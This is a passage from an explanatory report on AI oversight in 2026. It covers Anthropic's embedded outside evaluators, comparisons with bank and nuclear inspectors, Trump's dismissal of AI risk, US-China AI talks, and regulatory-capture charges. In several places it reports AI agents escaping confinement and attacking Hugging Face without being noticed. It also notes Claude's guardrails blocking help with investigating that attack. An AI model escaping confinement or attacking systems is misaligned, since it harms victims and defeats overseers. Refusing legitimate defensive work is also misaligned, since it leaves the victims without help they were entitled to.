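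On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The terms that Anthropic announced the next day gave METR much of what it wanted on publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

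Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public.
- METR is in the third, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

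SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier, so it still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, the danger that most alarmed senators in 2023. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom once the review is finished.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop a model

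Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. One of them, METR, gets its money from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI safety institute, and takes none from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the large consulting firm Accenture, although under Anthropic's own criteria evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

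The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer government or a pooled fund to pay for evaluation in the long run. A pooled fund would free evaluators from worrying about upsetting the one lab that pays them.

The published accounts of the METR arrangement do not specify who can dismiss the evaluators or on what grounds. Anthropic entered into it voluntarily and no federal law requires it to continue, so it could presumably end the arrangement, subject to any notice requirements in the agreements.

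Those accounts also don't mention any power to stop a training run or delay a release. In September Amodei wrote that third-party evaluators should confirm that companies have taken adequate time to make their models safe. That could mean that a company must hold a model back until the evaluators are satisfied, or only that the evaluators record afterwards that they were not. The terms announced in October support only the second, weaker reading.

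METR can still put pressure on Anthropic by publishing its findings. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that it had broken a safety promise would reach investors and customers as well as officials. But the pressure would come after the promise was broken, and it would be weakest when a company was in a hurry.

### The Accenture agreement

Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. An opinion article later wrongly described the partnership as Anthropic hiring Accenture for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's $1 billion is an expected investment in the field, not a fee paid to Accenture.

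Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture can work for other developers, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. When it announced the deal, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

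### An early test of publication

On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic that give some idea of what outsiders with inside access can tell the public. McCandlish says this work began well before the embedded evaluator commitment and is separate from it. For this work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team.

Anthropic gave METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview Anthropic's researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models, but that the pace could well increase further.

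Amodei published his call for a slowdown while the assessment was under way. He has always argued that one company slowing down alone achieves little, which counts against the easy charge of hypocrisy.

METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

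McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show others how to do the same. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from forming their own view of the evidence on a question where even the people who saw all of it were unsure. If Congress enacted Amodei's speed limits, the officials enforcing them would need access to evidence withheld from the public.

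The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic. It reviews the company's August assessment of the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider without access could have suspected this, but would have had little evidence for it.

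### What existed by December

By the end of November, six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices, SecureBio was conducting a review, and Anthropic had an early-stage partnership with Accenture. Anthropic had also held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

OpenAI had made less visible progress. It had taken part in the dispute over what reviewers could publish, but Tom's Hardware reported that as of mid-October, about a month after Altman's promise, the company had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators. Musk had not promised any evaluators at xAI. Both companies have signed the White House accord, which has its own provisions on outside auditors and evaluators.

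### What legal power adds

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for his plan. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to catch dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic uses the same comparison and admits it is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank must accept its examiners.

| Arrangement | Who employs the checkers | What they can see | Who learns what they find | What they can stop |
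|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The lab | Almost everything | Management, which decides what to publish | Whatever management lets them stop |
| Paid external auditor | A firm the lab hires | What the contract covers | The lab, and others if the contract or a law says so | Nothing, though the auditor can refuse to approve the lab's controls |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation the lab chooses | Nearly what an employee sees | The public, after redactions, if the evaluator has METR's terms | Nothing, under the terms made public so far |
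| Government examiner | The state | Whatever the law entitles the examiner to see | The agency, and sometimes the public | The agency can order changes and, in some industries, a shutdown |

Federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose or dismiss them. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, fine the bank, or remove the executives responsible.

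Nuclear power is an even closer parallel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and its rules require the owner to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Anthropic offers METR similar access, but a plant owner who refused it would be breaking federal rules. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. An embedded evaluator who found a comparable lapse at an AI lab could report it but could not order a shutdown.

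METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, and the bank is not allowed to release them. The public could therefore learn more about Anthropic from METR than it learns about a particular bank from examiners.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He says the banking comparison works against Anthropic because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with the flow of internal documents, though he still prefers the arrangement to having no outside evaluators. Krell sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the METR team's workload, but his point about the team's size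 is hard to dismiss. He suggests watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

Even a large staff of supervisors with strong legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses and had the authority to demand fixes, but they did not force the bank to make them in time.

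## The President's view that the danger is overstated

Congress would have to pass a bill to give outside evaluators the legal powers of a bank examiner, and President Trump could sign or veto it. When the AI labs appealed to the federal government in September 2026, he replied that the catastrophe they feared would not happen.

### What Trump said in September

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted reporters to ask Trump about the danger of AI. "It's going to be fine," he told a reporter that week, according to the Los Angeles Times. "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." When reporters asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none, and that his concern was the "very bad position" America would be in if it failed to win in AI.

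Trump made his strongest statements on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* quotes posts in which he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies and said his administration had already used it to stop Amodei from doing bad things. He also blamed the backlash against AI on a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, though polls and local protests point to causes such as electricity prices and jobs.

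Trump called it a hoax again that month in a phone call to Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He told Huang that robots "will not be taking over", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Raw Story, a left-leaning site usually hostile to Trump, reported in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) that he said on 21 September that the warnings came from "the same people" who had predicted everyone's death before.

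Taken literally, Trump's posts deny far more than extinction, because "all other things bad" would include cyberattacks, the subject of his June order. At the start of that order, he refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations". A few weeks later, his Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. So he seems to accept that AI can help people break into computers, but to reject the idea that it could escape human control or kill on a huge scale.

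### The best case for his view

Trump rarely gives his reasons at length, so a fair account has to borrow from his allies and from scientists who share his doubts.

The case for the President's view begins with uncertainty about the danger. No AI system has caused mass deaths. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal judgement, and he and Coxon both say that today's models could not cause extinction. A slowdown would immediately delay products and reduce investment, and perhaps delay medical discoveries. A president who slowed AI development in response to every frightening forecast would do so often, and many of the forecasts would be wrong.

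Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful version of the sceptical argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and factories take a long time to reorganise around a new tool, however fast it improves. That would give people time to notice and fix problems.

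They also doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI system power over people. What a system can do depends on the accounts, money and machines it can reach, and companies can limit that access with ordinary security methods. If a bank's computers blocked large transfers without a human signature, an AI agent that tried to empty customers' accounts would fail, whatever its goal.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan.

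The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a problem for these sceptics. OpenAI's agents escaped the kind of confinement that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on and coordinated a real attack without needing to understand the physical world. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI built its confinement badly and can now build it better. That is reasonable for one incident, but in September Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was already talking about repeated escapes.

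Narayanan and Kapoor do not share Trump's conclusion either. Because they are unsure about the risks, they want governments to gather evidence, for example through incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Their essay is also compatible with placing outside evaluators in the labs.

Trump's claim that the government already has enough power rests on a real case, the export controls on Anthropic's models. But officials knew about the models because Anthropic had told them, and the same power would do little against a danger that a lab had not disclosed.

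Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a more moderate version of Trump's argument about China on 13 September. He said that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, but that it also had to make sure the models were safe, and had to "do both things simultaneously".

Johnson's version doesn't depend on the warnings being a hoax. A person who thinks AI could well be catastrophic might still oppose an American pause, arguing that it would leave the most powerful systems with a government that has no free press to report an accident and no independent courts to stop one. I think this is the strongest form of the administration's case.

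 It holds up even if the labs are right about the danger.

Sacks, who also doubts the labs' motives, goes further than Johnson. He has warned that virtually any guardrail could concentrate power in a few large companies and let China overtake the United States, according to The Straits Times. In August 2025, while he was still AI czar, he argued on X that the pessimists had been wrong to expect one lab's model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. The leading models had stayed close together and kept overtaking one another. If that continues, any system that went wrong would face others of similar strength. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier makes rapid self-improvement seem more plausible than it did when Sacks wrote, but it does not mean one lab is pulling away.

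### How far behind China is

On 10 September Trump said the United States was "a year" ahead of China in AI, which he said people consider a lot. He did not say how he had measured the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, so Trump's figure is plausible but on the high side.

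Epoch's estimate is almost a year old, and any such estimate is rough because it depends on which tests the researchers choose. It can also miss models that a lab keeps private, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the true American lead may be longer than the lead measured from public models. Trump's officials, however, worry that newer Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI are catching up.

Trump also says that China "has no guardrails", which is wrong. Since 2023 Chinese regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the public. In *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told 环球时报 (Global Times) about newer rules on human-like AI and on agents. Although the Global Times belongs to the Communist Party and has a strong interest in making China look responsible,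 these rules do exist.

A better version of Trump's claim would be that China's rules deal mostly with political content and consumer protection. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may still help someone write malware.

Beijing's statements in September were mixed. On 14 September, the same day as Trump's posts, China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on the country. The foreign ministry, responding to the American debate, complained about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The spy chief was talking about the Party losing control, not humanity losing control. But the risk to the Party still gives China's leaders a selfish reason to restrain AI, and Washington can rely on that more than on expressions of shared concern.

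### Whether a race rules out every safety rule

The China argument is strongest against a long slowdown that only American labs observe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work would be valuable, but a two-year delay that Chinese labs did not match would turn even a one-year American lead into a one-year deficit. To avoid this, he proposes keeping advanced chips from China and seeking an agreement with it, but neither is certain to work.

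The argument is much weaker against a 30-day review. A lab can keep training its next model while officials test the current one, so the review delays the release without delaying research. Evaluators who read documents and interview staff should take even less time. Some safety rules would also protect the lead, such as a rule requiring labs to guard their models' parameters properly. If Chinese spies stole the parameters of the best American model, a seven-month lead could disappear almost immediately.

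A defender of Trump could reply that small delays add up, and that officials allowed to hold back a model for 30 days will soon want 60. This is a fair worry about how Congress would write the rules, and fixed deadlines would address much of it.

The stronger claim can be defended if the first company to master recursive self-improvement would pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it, as many people in the industry believe. Even a month might then matter. Trump seems to believe something similar, since he wrote on 14 September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the labs fear losing control of AI through this same runaway improvement, and if AI could settle a contest between two superpowers within months, it is hard to see why that danger would be a hoax.

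The administration's chip policy also suggests that it does not always put the race first. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. But Trump has put off tougher limits and has suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, another outlet's report reposted by HeadTopics. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but they slow China down without slowing any American lab. Fear of losing the race is therefore a stronger reason for strict chip controls than for refusing safety rules.

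### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump's officials showed interest in negotiating AI guardrails with China during his visit to Beijing in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos. When Xi Jinping came to Washington in late September, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to the headline of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts thought the agreement might matter more than the summit's trade deals.

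Treasury Secretary Bessent explained the plan in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents. They would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Bessent expects to discuss pre-release testing with Beijing even though Washington does not require it of American labs. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

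A week later it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on what each government knows about its own labs. OpenAI's researchers did not notice their agents attacking Hugging Face at the time, so Washington would have had no warning from them to pass on.

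Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

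The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen meeting brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Neither leader announced a limit on training frontier models or a way for one country to check the other's labs, so the talks are weak evidence that China would join a slowdown. They are some evidence that China will at least discuss the danger. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

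### Disagreement inside the administration

Bessent's role in the talks fits earlier reports that he and the Office of the National Cyber Director are the most worried in the administration. The industry source who told the Los Angeles Times about their concern also said the big labs were putting more effort into persuading lawmakers than into persuading the President. That source is one anonymous person from an industry that wants something from the government, but The Straits Times' sources describe a similar split.

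Bessent wants to beat China. His department helped draft the November chip restrictions, and he had complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict some of Nvidia's chips. He also wants protection against dangerous models, so at least one senior member of Trump's cabinet does not think the race rules out caution.

The Defense Department has been openly hostile to the people who give these warnings. In September it promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in an "AI-First" graphic on X. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, and some of Anthropic's early staff and investors had ties to it.

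The department had already fallen out with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models, and The Straits Times reports that the dispute made it harder for officials to agree on a framework for cyber risks. The reported dispute was over contract terms, and attributing it to dislike of effective altruism would be a guess.

Trump has not clearly chosen between his advisers. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that both Bessent and Vance belong to the new force. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, helps lead it, so the worried and the hostile departments will both have a say in its report.

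### A new name for AI

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". He had raised the idea at the United Nations a week earlier, complaining that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The order applies to new documents, including letters, websites and reports. It does not change existing laws or regulations, or give anyone new power over AI labs.

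Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the full text, describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The new name is confusing because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at practically everything, which Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet know how to align. Trump's order uses the term for everything that meets the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. An official who says that super intelligence is safe could mean the film program or the hypothetical AI. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a new legal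 definition.

In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The commission did not immediately explain how it would do so. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

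### After the November elections

Trump's tone had begun to change before the midterm elections. In mid-October he told a rally in Arizona that AI needed watching because it might become too "super", according to Kazpravda.kz's *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian.

On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress. Three days later Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor" of super intelligence and would help states that wanted to get rich from it, as Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reported. But in a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working with Democrats on them. He also said he did not want rules to put America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald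 Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

The interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded Trump that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. Trump replied that the risk was less real than people say and that the Justice Department could manage it. *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Lautier's French account, reports that he also said he had told the head of one large AI company to be ready to go to prison. By then the Justice Department had set up a task force on crimes involving AI. Prosecutors can punish someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, but usually only after the attack.

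Trump's tone had changed a great deal since he called the danger a hoax, but his position had changed less. He still thought the risk exaggerated, relied on criminal law and judged every rule by its effect on the AI race. The timing suggests that he was responding to the election as much as to any new evidence about AI. Lautier concludes that Trump accepts only guardrails that have not yet been written. Democrats plan to introduce bills in January that could include independent safety assessments of advanced models, and Trump will then have to say whether he objects to them.

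## The charge that safety warnings serve the largest labs

Trump has mainly answered the labs by saying they are wrong about the danger. David Sacks, who co-chairs his science and technology council, has mostly attacked their motives. He thinks the biggest labs talk about catastrophe to get rules that will hold back their competitors. People who agree with Sacks about little else share this suspicion, and economists had worked out a general version of it decades earlier.

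### Why a company might want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler published "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation it lives under, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. A government can help established firms by subsidizing them, fixing prices, limiting substitute products and keeping out newcomers. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since 1938.

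His explanation was that the winners have more reason to fight than the losers. Suppose a rule adds $5 to the price of 100 million airline tickets and ten airlines split the $500 million equally. Each airline gains $50 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while few passengers will write to Congress over $5.

Stigler overstated how reliably this works. In 1978 Congress began dismantling the board's control over fares and routes, although most airlines had opposed it, and two years later it did much the same for trucking. But companies clearly want some rules. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that reported spending on federal lobbying reached $5.3 billion in 2025, one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main federal market regulators. Companies probably didn't spend all of that money asking for fewer rules.

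In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that sincere campaigners can also help pass rules that businesses profit from. Some American towns and counties ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Even if the two groups never meet, the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers quietly profit from it.

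The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in June 2023, casting worried researchers as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. In Il Foglio's version, Amodei is both. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators and wants governments to make its competitors accept them too. The commitment alone takes time and money, but once every lab has the same obligation, Anthropic may have an advantage because it has already adapted. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can be profitable even when a company's own costs rise.

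### Sacks against Anthropic in October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people confronting AI to children frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The children turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that people who turn on the light to look at today's AI find a real creature they do not fully understand. He was afraid of the technology because he was optimistic about how far it would go.

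Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had recently backed California's SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Clark called the attack perplexing. He said that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard. Amodei published a longer reply on 21 October. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He added that the company had supported SB 53 partly because the bill's main duties did not apply to developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also listed points of agreement with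 the administration, including much of the AI Action Plan.

The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush small companies. Amodei's point about customers is weaker. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude pays Anthropic, but one that trains a competing model takes business from it. Anthropic could want the first kind to succeed and still be glad to see fewer of the second.

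### Open-weight rivals

In July 2026 Sacks warned that the labs selling closed models wanted their open-weight rivals removed. They would have an obvious reason to want this, because a company that charges for access to its model loses customers if somebody gives away one that is nearly as good.

In the days before the labs' employees published their letter on pacing, nearly every major technology company signed a separate letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief.

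The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also asks whether open models are the real target of Amodei's proposals, while conceding that he does not mention them. In its best example, Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in the July attack, because the guardrails on Anthropic's models prevented them from helping. Open models can therefore be valuable to the victims of a cyberattack, but this doesn't show that Anthropic wants them banned, and Amodei's not mentioning them in his essay is poor evidence of a plan to ban them.

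But the effect could come about without anyone intending it. If Congress required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply by switching off access, but the developer of an open-weight model could not. The requirement would make open release very difficult.

### The post of 13 September 2026

Sacks set out the charge most fully in a post the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Townhall (2026), a conservative site that agrees with him, reprints it in full. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that they had a duopoly on frontier AI and that he would support a decision to be responsible if their unreleased models frightened them. He then listed things they should stop pretending.

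The list mixes claims that records could confirm with predictions and guesses about what the two men want.

| Sacks's claim | Kind of claim | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The labs can slow down without permission | Factual about the law, predictive about the cost | What happens to a lab that pauses alone |
| They want an antitrust waiver to form a cartel | The request is a fact, the purpose a motive | The wording of the waiver and what the labs agree under it |
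| They want an approval process to replace liability | Motive, plus a prediction about the law | Whether the bills they support limit lawsuits |
| METR is not independent | Factual | Its funding, personal ties and freedom to publish |
| Its evaluators would police competitors that are not at the frontier | Predictive | Which developers a law covers and who chooses the evaluators |

Sacks is right at least that the labs don't need permission to slow down. No law makes a company train its next model, and both labs have held back a little. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks over the summer, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that considers advanced AI one of the world's most serious problems. In a 30 November post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed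 pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

A lab would lose more from a longer pause if the others carried on. According to Lawfare, the philosopher Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors called this a collective action problem. The labs might be better off if they all took more care, but each believes it will do better by carrying on.

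Sacks could answer that a duopoly has little to fear from the companies behind it, but each of the two would still have to worry about the other. In March, his colleague Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council spoke of "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that concentration did not seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). The market may have changed by September, but if his count was still right, a lab that paused alone had at least four competitors to worry about.

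Sacks ended by proposing a test. If the labs slowed down, they would earn goodwill, and if they didn't, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season "psyop". But a lab's refusal to slow down wouldn't show that its warnings were insincere, because an executive who believed them might also keep going if he expected his rivals to. The short pauses are mild evidence of sincerity, but 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released its Astra model after outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

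#### The waiver

Amodei did ask for relief from antitrust law. The American Conservative quotes him as seeking a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver is meant to let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is a fairly broad subject.

The request for an antitrust exemption hurt the labs in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, publicly doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By 7 October the administration was calling the bid "moat-digging", business slang for building lasting protection from competitors (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Lawmakers and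 some smaller technology companies shared that concern (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

As an alternative, Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it", but that is the kind of agreement for which Amodei wanted the waiver. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The suit may fail, but the legal risk the labs cite is real.

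The cartel charge is strongest in explaining how an agreement among the labs to slow down would work. Stigler wrote in 1964 that cartel members are always tempted to cheat, so a cartel lasts only if they can catch one another. The American Conservative gives the example of railway companies that lobbied for public rates so that none of them could secretly undercut the rest. Embedded evaluators could similarly reveal whether a lab was breaking an agreement to slow down. The labs would also save money, since they could all cut their enormous spending on training without falling behind.

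A real safety agreement would need the same checks, however, and would save the same money. It would differ from a cartel in what the labs agreed to limit. A ban on letting AI systems redesign themselves without human review fits the safety explanation. If the labs also fixed prices or divided up customers, they would be a cartel.

#### Liability, METR and the competitors

The liability claim has less behind it. In a Townhall column, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson says that Amodei's September essay never mentions product liability. He argues that an audit costs a big company and a small one roughly the same, while liability grows with the harm a product does, so a big lab would rather have audits. This is a sensible account of the incentives. (Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of the column at his request and concluded that the campaign looked like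 regulatory capture. It is a good joke, but it adds no evidence.)

A company can want audits without wanting to be rid of lawsuits. In the June framework published with his essay, Amodei proposed overriding state law only for the safety functions that a federal law would cover, leaving states free to regulate matters such as consumer protection. That is some evidence against the claim that the two aims go together, though a bill's final wording could still weaken people's right to sue.

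Readers can assess METR's independence by examining its financial ties, personal ties and contracts, without judging Amodei's character. Amodei openly wants governments to extend the use of evaluators to other frontier companies. Sacks counts only two companies as the frontier, so he sees this as a plan to police everybody else. Another Lawfare article notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Few people would call Google, Meta or xAI small, but whether the rules would cover them depends on where Congress draws the line.

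Sacks also wrote that the labs could face massive liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that after Hugging Face it was good business to give up some power for reliability. If he is right, a lab can profit from safety without hurting a rival. That makes its motives less noble, but it weakens the capture charge because the labs would have a reason to slow down even if no new rule applied to their competitors.

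### The version from the left

Left-wing opponents of monopoly are just as suspicious of the waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse". They write for the Washington Monthly and are from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. They still want safety talks, and their article proposes a way to structure them until what they consider real leadership arrives in Washington.

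David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, explains the left's objection at more length in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and the company could revise any part that got in its way.

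Sacks and Karpf agree up to this point but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks would leave the labs to the market and to product liability. Karpf also wants to keep liability, but he wants the government to force the labs to behave. He thinks evaluators will achieve little without the legal backing that bank supervisors have, and he cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the commission could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively.

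They also disagree about what capture looks like. Sacks looks for it in demanding rules that only the largest companies can afford, while many on the left see it in weak rules that the companies helped to write and that would cost the big labs almost nothing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* complains that most AI safety work has been voluntary and led by industry, and that companies such as Scale AI helped to set standards at the American and British safety institutes.

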